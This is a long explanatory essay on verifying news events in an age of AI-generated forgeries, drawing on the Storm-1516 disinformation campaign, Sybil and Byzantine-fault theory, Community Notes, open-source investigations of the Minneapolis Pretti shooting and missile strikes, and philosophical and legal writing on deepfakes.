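The bookshops were not trying to hide their copying, but a forger can hide it by having a language model rewrite every copy. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) studied 2,646 French articles from 84 fake news sites run by a pro-Russian operation known as Storm-1516. On 50 of the sites they found text from the AI model that should not have been published, such as comments on its own task. One article included a complete checklist of ten instructions. The model had to rewrite the original in French, change it while preserving its essence, and remove any mention of other media. It also had to condemn the French president and speak well of Putin.

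Nearly 10% of these articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% in a sample from French newspapers. The higher share is a sign of recycling, but a filter that removed articles with that much overlap would still have passed about 90% of them. The 90% figure doesn't show how many copies the filter would miss, since the articles may have come from different originals. Removing the names of other media makes a common original harder to find.

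A forger can defeat Dong and colleagues' method by varying the details of a false report. Rewording alone shouldn't work, because the method compares answers rather than sentences. But its basic model treats any two answers that do not match exactly as completely different. Suppose two forged sites both report a strike on the bridge but disagree about four details, such as the minute and the number of casualties. Even if the program had already marked the strike as false, the ratio for copying would be 40.2 × 0.2⁴, or about 0.06, slightly lower than the result for Sources 1 and 2, which were independent. Varying the details splits the votes on each one, so the forger loses some support for them but keeps every vote for the strike.

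The evidence of copying is even weaker for a yes-or-no question. If "struck" is the only possible wrong answer, independent sources will often make the same mistake, so a shared mistake has a ratio of only 4.2 instead of 40.2.

Dong and colleagues' extension for similar answers doesn't solve this. It counts each answer as some support for others like it, which helps when two bookshops spell an author's name differently. But it would also count 14:02 and 14:05 as support for each other, even if one forger had invented both.

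A forger can also fill the sites with accurate news and plant a lie only when it matters. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that copy detection is ineffective when sources copy from a good source, because there are few shared mistakes to find. Each fake site would also build up a high accuracy score, which would give the lie more weight.

Traces of the AI model offer limited help. Icard and colleagues' tests suggested that the campaign had used models from the Llama 3 family and perhaps from Mistral. Anyone can download these models, so two articles written with the same model may have different authors. An investigator learns more by asking where each site got its information about the strike. Sites that cannot name a witness, recording or document of their own add no evidence for the claim, however differently they word it.

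### Why counting accounts fails

A forger may not need websites. They can use a language model to run hundreds of social media accounts, each with its own biography, spelling habits and opinions, and have 300 of them report hearing an explosion at the bridge. The reports would look more varied than copied articles because each persona could describe slightly different details.

John Douceur of Microsoft Research analysed this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), well before such personas were easy to create. In a Sybil attack, one participant in a network pretends to be many. Someone who knows the other participants only through messages can't tell two people from one person with two accounts. Douceur considered testing members with a task that uses up a limited resource, such as a puzzle that each member's computer must solve within a minute. But if the slowest honest member's computer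 can solve one puzzle in that time, an attacker with 1,000 times its computing power can solve 1,000 and pass as 1,000 members.

Everyone must also take the test at the same time, because otherwise the attacker can use one computer to qualify for any number of accounts, one after another. Letting existing members vouch for new ones also fails once the attacker has enough accounts to vouch for more. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources.

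A platform can act as that authority by charging a fee or checking passports. Varying the personas doesn't help the forger avoid the fee, because an account costs the same however original its posts are. But at $10 per account, a crowd of 10,000 costs $100,000, which an army might be willing to pay to hide who struck the bridge. The forger can also buy or steal accounts that real people opened. And an identity check shows only that there is one person per account, not that the person saw anything or thinks independently of the others.

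### Reaching agreement among liars

If identity checks work and the number of participants is fixed, the question is how many liars the group can tolerate. Lamport, Shostak and Pease answered a version of it in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which generals around a city must agree by messenger on whether to attack, although some of them are traitors. Without signatures, a group that may include f traitors needs at least 3f + 1 members to guarantee agreement, so tolerating three traitors requires at least ten members.

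A group of three is too small to cope with even one liar. Suppose an official phones two newsrooms about the bridge. The official tells Newsroom A that it was struck, but Newsroom B tells A that the official said it was intact. Either the official told the newsrooms different stories or B is lying about its call. A hears the same words in both cases, so it has no way to tell which of them is lying.

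With a third newsroom, C, each newsroom can tell the other two what it heard and then take the majority of the three versions. If only B is lying, A and C each have two reports of "struck" against one of "intact". If the official is the liar and told only B that the bridge was intact, all three newsrooms have the same three versions and reach the same conclusion.

With signatures that nobody can forge, honest members can reach agreement however many traitors there are. If the official signs each statement, B cannot alter it when passing it on, and the newsrooms can compare statements and discover the lie if the official signs two that contradict each other.

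The bound already allows for traitors who plan together and tell each member something different, but it assumes that there are no more than f of them. A shared failure that corrupts more than f members, such as a flaw in software they all use, removes the guarantee. A Sybil attack, in which a forger adds fake members, can also remove it. Ten newsrooms can tolerate three liars, but if three are already lying and a forger registers a fake eleventh, the group has four liars and would need at least thirteen members to tolerate them.

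Lamport and colleagues also assume that the receiver of each message knows who sent it, which is harder to ensure on the telephone now that AI can clone voices. A more fundamental problem is that the honest members can agree on something false. If an honest official believes a forged video and reports a strike, the procedure ensures that every honest newsroom records the same false report.

### Community Notes and agreement across political lines

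Community Notes, a system on X, does not treat every vote as equal evidence. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. To publish a note, the system looks for support from people who usually disagree with each other. It predicts each rating with a formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the average level of ratings, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The last term represents viewpoint. The program places each rater (f_u) and each note (f_n) on a scale derived from past ratings, without anyone labelling them left or right. If only raters at one end of the scale like a note, the last term accounts for their high ratings and i_n stays low. If raters at both ends find it helpful, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so i_n rises. The core program publishes a note if i_n reaches 0.40, f_n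 is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

The method reduces one kind of shared error, the kind caused by political bias. Ten supporters of one party may make the same mistake about the bridge because they all want to blame the same army. People who want to blame opposite sides are less likely to agree on a falsehood because of bias.

There is fairly good evidence that the notes are accurate. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Other studies found that notes reduced reposts of misleading posts by 45% to 62%.

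The main weakness of Community Notes is that few appear in time. X publishes about 9% of proposed notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an average delay of 26 hours for January 2021 to January 2025. Historically, about 80% of a post's engagement happened before the note became visible. X has allowed AI programs to write notes since July 2025, but people still rate them, so the shortage is now of ratings rather than notes.

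Part of the delay is deliberate. Laprevotte calculates that the core program in effect starts each note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness, which prevents a few early votes from deciding the result. A note whose raters' average support is 0.8, after allowing for generosity and viewpoint, needs nine ratings to reach the threshold, and one with average support of 0.6 needs 18. Among roughly 530,000 notes that had met every core requirement except the helpfulness threshold, about a third would have passed with enough further ratings of the same quality.

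In late 2025, X added a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. Laprevotte proposes going further by publishing a note if its support is at least as strong, on several measures, as that of notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 that X had not. When both systems published a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier. A broader sample of raters found the additional notes about as helpful as those only X had published.

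Quicker publication would also make manipulation easier. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated notes and ratings. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they knew to be helpful, the system stopped publishing helpful notes. A coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the specific notes it targeted. The simulations do not show how often such attacks happen on X. Even with honest raters, the system failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes in the larger simulations.

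*Gaming Consensus* (2026) finds that coordinated groups can also promote a note by faking agreement between apparently opposed users. X has introduced measures to reduce this risk. The formula can only measure disagreement in past ratings, and accounts that have disagreed before may still belong to one group.

Honest raters can also be misled together. A forger might write one version of the bridge story for the government's supporters and another for its opponents, and both groups might approve a note that repeats the claim. The raters would be politically independent, but their information would come from the same person. ISD, citing DFRLab's research, reports that Community Notes have linked heavily to the Pravda network. Raters from opposite sides who follow such a link to check a note are consulting the same source.

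## Checking a recorded event against other evidence

Open-source investigators work from material that anyone can obtain, such as social media posts, maps, satellite images and public records. Their main professional guide is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It divides an investigation into six phases: searching, deciding what is worth collecting, collecting it, preserving it, verifying it and analyzing it. Investigators usually repeat the cycle, because their findings lead to new searches. To verify an item, they examine its source, the file and the content, and check that the three are consistent.

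### The bridge video, step by step

Suppose an investigator receives the video of the strike on the bridge at 14:00, without a signature. She first searches the web for earlier copies of its frames. A copy from last year would prove that the video doesn't show today's strike. This search catches old footage with a new caption, but a newly generated video passes because no earlier copy exists. The Berkeley Protocol recommends the phrase "first copy found online" rather than "first copy online", because someone may have deleted an earlier copy, or shared the video by email or in a private group before it appeared in public.

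Next, the investigator looks at the uploader. The account's other posts may show whether its owner is in the right country, and the owner's affiliations and income may reveal a motive. To pass this check, a forger needs an account with a believable local history. The investigator can also ask the uploader for the original file and anything else they filmed that afternoon. A forger who made only one clip would then have to make others consistent with it.

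She compares the bridge, the skyline and the road signs with maps and older photographs to find the location. This reveals whether the video shows a different bridge. But a forger can give an AI model a genuine photograph of the right bridge as a starting point, so a match is little evidence that anyone struck the bridge.

Shadows can help establish the time of day an event was recorded. On level ground, a lamp post of height H casts a shadow of length H / tan(h), where h is the sun's angle above the horizon. That length usually fits two times of day, one before noon and one after, and the shadow's direction shows which is right. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so measuring the direction to within 5° gives the time to within roughly 20 minutes, depending on the latitude and season. The date is harder to establish, because the sun follows nearly the same path on 21 April as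 on 21 August, but weather records may rule out one of the two dates. A forger can pass both checks by calculating the sun's position and looking up the weather, so the checks mainly catch careless fakes and footage from another season.

If other people filmed the strike, the investigator can line up the recordings at the flash and check whether the same bus, shout or second explosion appears at the same moment in each. The investigator can also check the sound delay. Sound travels about 340 metres per second, so a camera 680 metres from the bridge should record the bang two seconds after the flash. A shorter delay would suggest that someone added the sound later or that the camera was somewhere else. A forger would have to get both the view and the sound delay right in every recording.

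The investigator should obtain a satellite image from the satellite company and not from a post, because faking an image is easy but getting the fake into the company's archive is much harder. The Berkeley Protocol has a fake satellite image on its cover, which Ahmed Elgamal made with an AI platform. The investigator should also ask the operator of the traffic sensor for its log and compare it with logs from nearby roads. If the bridge closed at 14:00, traffic on the next bridge should have risen soon afterwards, and a forger who altered one log would have to alter the others to match. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) also recommends the tracking sites Flightradar24 and MarineTraffic for military movements. Ships queuing below the bridge would be useful evidence, but a map showing no aircraft would not, since military aircraft can switch off their transponders.

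Finally, she interviews witnesses. She asks open questions and listens for unpublished details, such as which lane was closed for repairs. Someone repeating a viral post wouldn't know these. A forger would have to brief a false witness on details the forger may not know, and the witness would still have to answer follow-up questions. Because AI can imitate a voice on the telephone, she meets witnesses on the riverbank and asks them to point out where they were standing.

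### Six videos of a shooting in Minneapolis

On 24 January 2026, Border Patrol agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive-care nurse. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said that Pretti had "approached" officers with a handgun and reacted violently when they tried to disarm him. She said an agent had fired in self-defence. Several bystanders had filmed the encounter.

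*How We Determined That Minneapolis Videos Contradicted Federal Officials* (Scheffler, 2026) describes how the New York Times's Visual Investigations team tested the official account of Pretti's shooting. The team searched the web and approached eyewitnesses for footage. It relied on six bystander videos of the shooting and collected about a dozen more of what happened before and after. Clips in this kind of work often last only a few seconds, and many are blurred or obstructed. The team synchronised the videos and studied hands, postures and words frame by frame. Several people assessed the same footage and checked each other's conclusions to guard against confirmation bias. The Times published its first analysis on the day of the shooting. The team found that Pretti was holding a phone when agents first approached him, and that he did not appear to pose a threat when they shot him.

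CBS News' *Visual investigation, witness accounts of deadly Minneapolis shooting* (2026) shows how a second camera angle can fill a gap in the first. In one video, an officer in a grey jacket reaches into the scuffle empty-handed and comes out holding a gun. Another shows him taking it from Pretti's waistband. The first shot came one second later, while the officer was turning away with the gun. Pretti was therefore armed, and the police chief said he had a permit, but the videos contradict the suggestion that he approached officers holding the gun.

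Both newsrooms used footage credited to Reuters, so they were partly interpreting the same recordings. The sworn statements of two witnesses are better corroboration. One had been at the scene, and the other, a paediatrician, had watched from an apartment window with a partly blocked view. Neither saw Pretti brandish a gun. In a preliminary report to Congress, the agents' own agency did not mention him reaching for his weapon, although it had every reason to include that if it had happened. The agency also reported that two agents had fired. The Times had counted two as well, while CBS had been unable to tell from its videos.

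Altered pictures of the shooting circulated too. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, traced one to Google's Gemini and noted that an officer in it had no head. US Senator Dick Durbin displayed an altered picture on the Senate floor, and his office told AFP that staff hadn't noticed the changes, according to SpaceDaily. Anyone who doubted these pictures could compare them with the videos.

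The footage left some questions unanswered. FactCheck.org's *Video Analyses at Odds with DHS Statements on Minneapolis Shooting* (2026) warned that the investigation was at an early stage and that more information should emerge. Scheffler says his team often cannot establish why someone acted as they did.

### How many checks several recordings provide

An investigator can compare each of n recordings with the n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 different pairs. Six videos make 15 pairs, and a seventh would add six more.

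Suppose a forger fakes each video separately, and each pair has its own 10% chance of containing a visible contradiction, such as a car that is red in one video and blue in the other. The chance of getting away with it then falls quickly:

| Forged recordings | Pairs to compare | Chance that no pair conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 3 | 73% |
| 6 | 15 | 21% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.9% |

These figures overstate the forger's difficulty, because the comparisons are not independent. If five videos all agree with a sixth about when the explosion happened, they also agree with each other. A forger who first writes down where every vehicle was at every second only has to make six videos match that plan, and the videos in all 15 pairs will then agree. If software can build the whole scene and render every view from it, the forger has to create only one scene. More views would still expose more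 of the scene to inspection, but the risk of a contradiction would no longer grow with the number of pairs.

AI researchers are working on generating consistent views of the same scene for legitimate purposes, mainly to simulate traffic for self-driving cars. *Momentum* (2026) reports that objects can duplicate or disappear between viewpoints when a model generates footage for groups of cameras independently. Investigators could look for these faults. *SyncVid* (Farhad G., 2026) finds that earlier methods handle static scenes well but often have difficulty keeping fine moving detail consistent.

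Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *GenOne*, published in November, avoid generating the views separately. Their system simulates the seven cameras on a car in two stages:

1. A generator produces one compact description of the scene and how it changes, starting from the first camera images and the positions of nearby vehicles.
2. A decoder turns that description into a video for each camera, using the camera's position and direction.

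An extra camera adds work only to the second stage. Generating the scene took 2 minutes 49 seconds of processor time, compared with 29 minutes 14 seconds for a version that generated each view separately.

GenOne makes three-second clips of driving scenes, and only for camera arrangements like those in its training data, whereas bystanders at a bridge would be standing in unpredictable places with moving phones. GenOne's compact description can't preserve everything equally well, so the researchers gave priority to vehicles. Other systems relax some of these limits. Momentum coordinates several groups of eight cameras in different places that see the same objects. *UniView* (2026) starts from a single video. It freezes the first moment, generates views of the scene from other viewpoints, and animates each one in sync with the original. A forger with one convincing video of the bridge could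 use a method like this to make a second video that appears to come from a witness across the river.

This research makes agreement between recordings of unknown origin weaker evidence than the number of matching pairs suggests. If one model made all the recordings, they could all be false for the same reason, as when a forger controls every witness. The research does not show that anyone has deceived investigators with a set of matching videos.

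A genuine recording makes the forger's task harder, because the fakes must also agree with footage the forger may never have seen. Suppose five of six bridge videos are fake and the sixth comes from a passing driver's dashboard camera. Ten of the 15 pairs compare one fake with another, and a shared scene could make all of those agree. The other five compare a fake with the driver's video. If that video shows traffic crossing an intact bridge at 14:05, it contradicts all five fakes. The forger also can't know what other footage will turn up later.

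### Missile fragments outside two schools

Schellmann and colleagues use the example of a missile fragment outside a school, shown in a picture the New York Times published in March 2026. *A missile fragment in a schoolyard* (Shaar-Yashuv, 2026) explains how the picture was taken. The school is in Peduel, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank, where families were sheltering overnight on 23 March. Meitar Cohen, a teaching assistant, said that phone warnings woke them around midnight, followed by a siren and a loud explosion. When someone later texted her a picture of the fragment, she assumed AI had made it, but her child Maayan, a pupil at the school, recognised the place at once. Cohen let Maayan and some friends go to see the fragment, which is when Shaar-Yashuv photographed it. Jeffrey Lewis, a weapons expert at the Middlebury Institute, identified it as part of a Ghadr or Emad, two variants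 of Iran's Shahab-3 missile.

The Times didn't need a forensic test to authenticate this picture, because its own photographer took it. Other people also saw the fragment. Channels TV (2026) carries a picture by Maya Levin of the news agency AFP of children playing with it on the same day. Israel National News' *Missile fragment falls in Peduel school* has a third photographer's picture and reports that police and engineering teams came to the site. Anyone faking the event would have had to put a large piece of an Iranian missile in the schoolyard or get all these people to take part.

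Lewis's identification is evidence of what the object was, but he could not tell from a photograph whether someone had moved it there. The siren, the explosion and the teams at the site matter more for that question. Schellmann and colleagues describe the school as being in Israel, so even a report about verification can contain a slightly wrong caption.

Earlier that month the Times had examined fragments under much worse conditions. On 28 February, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, and reportedly killed at least 175 people, most of them children. Iran's state broadcaster then posted photographs of missile parts on a table near the ruins. The Irish Times' *Fragments of US-made missile seen in photos taken by Iran* (2026), a reprint of the Times's article, says it was unclear where or how the parts were recovered.

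The reporters began with the markings. One part bore the label "SDL ANTENNA", for a satellite data link antenna used in newer Tomahawk cruise missiles, and a contract number that they traced to a US military order from 2014. Another carried the name of Globe Motors, an Ohio company whose defence contracts appear in public spending records. The parts also matched fragments from earlier Tomahawk attacks in Yemen, recorded in the Open Source Munitions Portal's archive of weapon remains. Trevor Ball, a former US army bomb disposal technician who works with the investigative group Bellingcat, independently identified the parts as coming from a Tomahawk.

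A forger can pass these checks by looking up the same contract numbers and copying the same archive pictures. Genuine parts from another strike would also pass them all, and Ball had identified similar remnants at other sites in Iran. The markings therefore supported the claim that the parts came from a Tomahawk, but not the claim that it had hit the school.

Evidence about the attack itself helped to fill that gap. A video released by an Iranian news agency showed a Tomahawk striking another building in the naval base beside the school, and Open Source Munitions Portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* (2026) notes that investigators had matched the footage to that area. The United States had released videos of its ships firing Tomahawks on the day of the strike, and its top general had said they hit targets along Iran's southern coast. Iran has no Tomahawks,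 although President Trump suggested that it had fired the missile. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a US military investigation had preliminarily found that an American Tomahawk hit the school, possibly because of outdated targeting data. American officials had no motive to support an Iranian forgery, so their finding was much stronger corroboration than another photograph from Iranian television would have been.

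Such findings don't always end the dispute. In April, The New York Times (2026) published further evidence that American Precision Strike Missiles had struck civilian sites, including a school and homes, in Lamerd, another Iranian city. The US military denied attacking Lamerd on the day of the strikes, and said the missile in one video was closer in length to Iran's Hoveyzeh missile.

### Records made before the event

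The Yemen photographs were useful partly because they were too old to have been taken to support a claim about a school in Minab. Routine records have the same advantage. Web archives save pages, and satellites photograph bridges, before anyone knows which will matter. A forger can build an organisation's website today and fill it with ten years of backdated articles, but can't easily insert them into an archive that was saving pages throughout those years. However, an archived page shows only what the site displayed on a certain date, and a forger could have posted false articles there long before using them.

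Some useful records are private, such as the data from the traffic sensor on the bridge. The sensor's operator can still let others check later that the data hasn't changed, by publishing a digest of each hour's data in an append-only log. This is a public list that accepts new entries and lets outsiders detect any change to old ones. The software hashes the entries' digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one digest remains, called the root. Changing an old entry changes the root, so anyone who kept an earlier root can detect the change. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 other digests, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The log's operator could cheat by showing different roots to different people, so outside observers need to compare the roots they receive.

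If the sensor's operator publishes the digest for 14:00 to 15:00 at 15:00, anyone who wants to hide the bridge closure has to change the data before then. A log altered the next day would not match the published digest. The digest does not protect against a sensor that recorded the wrong thing.

A trusted timestamp on the bridge video has the same limit. A timestamp of 14:20 shows that the file existed by then, whether the video is real or fake. But it restricts what a forger could have known. If the video shows a police van that appears in other footage first released at 18:00, a forger would have had to see the van or guess that detail before 14:20.

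If only digests are published, a forger could also make 24 videos, each showing the strike at a different hour, timestamp them all before the day begins, and later release only the one with the right hour. The other 23 would stay hidden because a digest doesn't reveal the contents of its file. An archive that stores the videos themselves would prevent this, and a log that identifies who submitted each digest would at least show that one person submitted all 24.

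Investigators can also preserve a record as soon as they find it. Graphic footage may be the best evidence of a crime, but platforms are especially likely to remove it. The Berkeley Protocol's minimum for court evidence is the web address, the page's source code and a dated image of the full page. It also recommends saving the embedded media and metadata, noting who collected the material and from which computer, and computing a hash immediately. Investigators should leave the original untouched and work on copies. IT experts recommend at least three copies on two kinds of storage, with one kept in a different place.

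The hash shows that nobody has changed the file since the investigator collected it. Archivists call this authenticity, but courts use the word more broadly. The hash doesn't show what happened to the video before collection. Someone with access to both the file and the stored hash could also replace both, but publishing the hash in an append-only log would expose the replacement.

### Time, money and false reference points

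This checking takes people and time. Schellmann and colleagues observe that mostly only the largest and best-funded media organisations can afford the specialists, databases and tools. A forger, by contrast, can reuse a trained model. Training GenOne occupied 384 processors for about 586 hours, but it only has to be done once, and each new scene then takes only minutes. Investigators can reuse some resources too, such as the munitions archive, but they still have to find the witnesses and study the footage afresh for every event.

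Official evidence can take much longer to arrive than bystander video. Minnesota prosecutors announced on 13 July, 170 days after the Pretti shooting, that the federal government had handed over body-camera footage and officers' statements in the case, according to *Feds turn over evidence in killings of Renee Good, Alex Pretti* (Nesterak, 2026). On 1 October, *Minneapolis ICE shootings* (Blume, 2026) reported that the investigations were still far from over. The Times had dealt with this delay by publishing what the first videos established and adding to it later. An investigator at the bridge could likewise report by evening that the video shows the right place and wait for the satellite images before confirming the strike.

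The reference points are also getting less secure. Schellmann and colleagues argue that journalists never defined an authoritative source very precisely, and in practice relied on such sources being hard to fabricate. A forger can now supply the bridge video along with a website for the company that runs the sensor, a maintenance report, and an engineer who will answer questions on a video call. If each of these three supporting items needs three further checks, the investigator has 12 things to verify instead of three.

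She can stop checking sooner if she finds each source's contact details without relying on the uploader. She might find the sensor company's telephone number in a city contract from years ago, or ask the city's engineers who maintains the bridge. If she uses the number on the website that the uploader sent her, the uploader may have faked the company, the report and the engineer.

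## What philosophers and courts say about undetectable fakes

Suppose the investigator finds nothing wrong with the bridge video, and no test of the file could show it was fake even if it was. She can still ask who filmed it, who passed it on and what else happened that afternoon. Philosophers have argued since 2020 about how much anyone can learn from a recording when tests can't rule out a fake. Courts have faced a similar problem for centuries, because a witness can lie without anything in the testimony showing it.

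### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, starts from testimony, which in philosophy means passing on knowledge by telling it. Believing strangers is usually reasonable, Rini argues, partly because anyone who regularly misleads others gets a reputation as a liar or an idiot. Recordings make it easier to catch such people. The worry about deepfakes follows in four steps:

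1. Recordings expose false testimony, and the risk that a recording exists discourages people from giving it.
2. Recordings can do this because watching one is more like seeing an event than like hearing someone describe it.
3. When anyone can fake a recording, it becomes only as reliable as the person who supplies it.
4. Recordings then no longer keep testimony in check, and people have less reason to tell the truth.

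Rini supports the first step with political scandals. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and resigned within weeks of handing over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. In 2017 Donald Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired. No tapes appeared, and many observers then believed Comey more, since he had good reason to tell the truth about conversations that Trump might have taped. Rini suspects that false testimony has declined generally since recording became widespread, but offers no measurements. The claim also covers only public events, because most people don't expect a camera to be running at home.

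The second step depends on a difference between cameras and painters. Rini had visited a temple in Sicily and felt that something was wrong with a nineteenth-century painting of it. A photograph confirmed that the painter had chosen a viewing angle that does not exist. A painting, like a spoken report, depends on its maker's skill and honesty, whereas a camera records whatever is in front of it, including things the photographer never noticed.

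Stalin's retouchers were removing people from photographs long before Photoshop. Rini argues that photographs have kept this advantage anyway because people who doubt a picture can ask for video, and then for more video. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign answered that none of the 100 or more cameras and reporters present had captured it, and journalists then found two videos from different angles. Nobody could then plausibly claim that both had been faked overnight. That claim will become more believable as generators get better at rendering one scene from several viewpoints.

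### How much information a video carries

The philosopher Don Fallis describes the loss in terms of probability. As Cavedon-Taylor explains in *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Fallis treats a video as a signal. A signal R carries the information that S is true if

P(R | S) > P(R | not S),

and it carries more information the larger the first probability is relative to the second. The likelihood ratio is a convenient measure of this.

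Suppose a convincing video of the bridge strike turns up online 60% of the time after a real strike, but only 1% of the time when nothing has happened, because fakes are expensive. The likelihood ratio is then 60, and an investigator who initially gives the strike a 1% probability raises it to 38% when she sees the video. If cheap generators make a fake turn up 20% of the time when nothing has happened, the ratio drops to 3 and she raises the probability to only 3%.

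As fakes become more common, genuine videos become weaker evidence, even though they haven't changed. Fallis compares them to coral snakes, whose coloured stripes are a sign of venom. If harmless king snakes with similar stripes become more common, the stripes become a less reliable sign, even on a coral snake.

Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, raises a related problem about luck. In the paper's example, a hacker adds fake tumours to all but one of a batch of lung scans, and a radiologist happens to examine the untouched one and correctly finds it clear. The radiologist could easily have opened an altered scan instead, and many philosophers deny that a lucky true belief is knowledge. An editor deciding whether to publish the bridge video mostly doesn't need to settle whether such a belief counts as knowledge, because the likelihood ratio already shows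 how far to trust the video.

### Why better detectors would not be enough

Harris (2024), in *AI or Your Lying Eyes*, doubts that better detectors are the remedy for fakes that are hard to tell from real recordings. Deepfakes can make people reject true things as well as believe false ones. In 2022 a crude fake showed President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. It had little effect, but Hany Farid, whose team later examined the McConnell photograph, warned that some viewers might doubt Zelenskyy's next real broadcast.

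In tests, detectors mistake some genuine pictures for fakes. But Harris's argument would apply even to a detector that had caught every fake so far. Viewers could not confirm that it had, and those who best understood its limits would worry most about what it might be missing. Labeling some fakes can also make the unlabeled ones more believable.

Harris also objects that detectors undermine people's ability to judge for themselves. Phones and social media let people see distant events with their own eyes. A detector may react to signs that no human can perceive, so following it means trusting a program over what one sees. Harris accepts that a warning can usefully prompt a second look. The objection seems the weakest of those raised, since people rely on thermometers in much the same way and lose nothing by it.

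### Norms, mimics and trusted sources

Habgood-Coote (2023) rejects Rini's second step in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, where the comparison with thermometers is central. Trusting a thermometer means relying on the people who design, make and maintain thermometers, just as trusting a news photograph means relying on a profession that punishes manipulation as misconduct. People kept trusting news photographs after digital editing made photographs easy to alter, because the profession's norms against manipulation survived.

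On this view, deepfakes break the norms of a shared practice and make it less reliable. Like the loss Fallis describes, this is a matter of degree. Deepfakes can't stop viewers from simply seeing events for themselves, because viewers never did. Habgood-Coote also questions whether testimony needs a superior kind of evidence to keep it honest, because different people's testimony can be checked against each other. Such corroboration works only if their errors are independent.

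Professional norms explain trust in a news agency's pictures better than trust in a stranger's, because a stranger, like the person who uploads the bridge video, has no press credentials to lose. Investigators trusted the bystander videos from Minneapolis because other evidence supported them.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, shallow epistemic graves*, answer Fallis by extending the comparison with snakes. They accept that deepfakes may produce more false signals but argue that the threat might still be negligible. If harmless mimics became too common, predators would stop avoiding striped snakes, and the stripes would no longer protect the mimics. Likewise, if fakes were everywhere, people would ignore them and forgers would gain nothing. Before that point, the cost of making fakes and the punishment of harmful ones should limit their number.

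Faking has become much easier, which weakens that part of the defence. The comparison also fails when a forger wants people to ignore recordings, because a mimic snake is worse off when predators disregard stripes. An army that has struck a bridge, for example, benefits when the public disregards videos. Rini makes a similar point about authoritarian governments, which can flood the public with conflicting fakes until people stop trusting any source.

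In an earlier paper, from 2021, Harris offered a more practical defence, arguing that a video's value as evidence depends on who presents it as well as on what it shows. Suppose a careful broadcaster shows its own crew's footage after 30% of real strikes, but shows false footage of this kind in only 0.1% of cases where there was no strike. The likelihood ratio is 300, which raises the investigator's probability that a strike happened from 1% to 75%, even when fakes are easy to make. The broadcaster cannot vouch for a clip sent in by a stranger as it can for its own crew's footage.

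### How courts learned to live with lies

Trusted sources are scarce in a trial, where each side wants to win and may have much to lose. Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) therefore choose the courtroom as a severe test in *Deepest Fakes*. Their "deepest fakes" cost nothing to make, and nobody can tell them from genuine recordings by examining the content. The paper concludes that courts can manage even these fakes, because courts already manage witnesses, who can lie without spending anything.

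Medieval courts often avoided choosing between two sworn stories. An accused person might have to carry a hot iron for nine paces, and three days later the court would inspect the burns for God's verdict. The Church withdrew its support for such ordeals in 1215, and juries decided more cases. But for centuries courts refused to hear testimony from many of the people they thought likely to lie, including the parties themselves, their spouses, convicted criminals and atheists. Legislatures in Britain and America began to abolish these exclusions in the 1840s.

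Courts now let almost anyone testify, although people can tell truth from lies only about 54% of the time. According to Diamantis and colleagues, this is workable because lawyers cross-examine witnesses and compare their stories with other evidence, which gives jurors context beyond a witness's face and words.

Photographs presented the same difficulty. In the 1860s the photographer William Mumler produced portraits in which the ghosts of relatives floated above the sitters, and experienced photographers who watched him work could not find the trick. Yet in 1882 Georgia's highest court wrote that it could imagine no "more impartial and truthful witness than the sun", whose light had made the picture. New York's highest court had been more cautious in 1881. It treated a photograph like a painted portrait, which the jury could consider if other testimony showed it to be a good likeness.

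### Rule 901 and the proposals to change it

Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence sets a fairly low bar for admitting a recording. The party offering it must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is probably what the party says it is. The judge decides whether the party has done so, and the jury then decides whether the recording is genuine and how much it proves.

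A video commonly passes this test in one of two ways. A witness who saw the event can testify that the video shows it accurately, in which case the video illustrates the testimony. If nobody saw the event, a witness can explain why the recording system is reliable. In one bank robbery case, the camera started only after the robbers had locked the staff in the vault. The court admitted the pictures after government witnesses described how the camera worked, how someone had removed the film straight after the robbery, and who had held it since.

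The rule lets someone who knows a person's voice identify it on a recording, but that witness could sincerely mistake an AI imitation for the real voice. Diamantis and colleagues expect the rule to adapt without amendment, because what would persuade a reasonable jury depends on what jurors know about fakes. As cloning spreads, a witness's recognition of a voice will be less persuasive, and lawyers will need more evidence to authenticate a recording.

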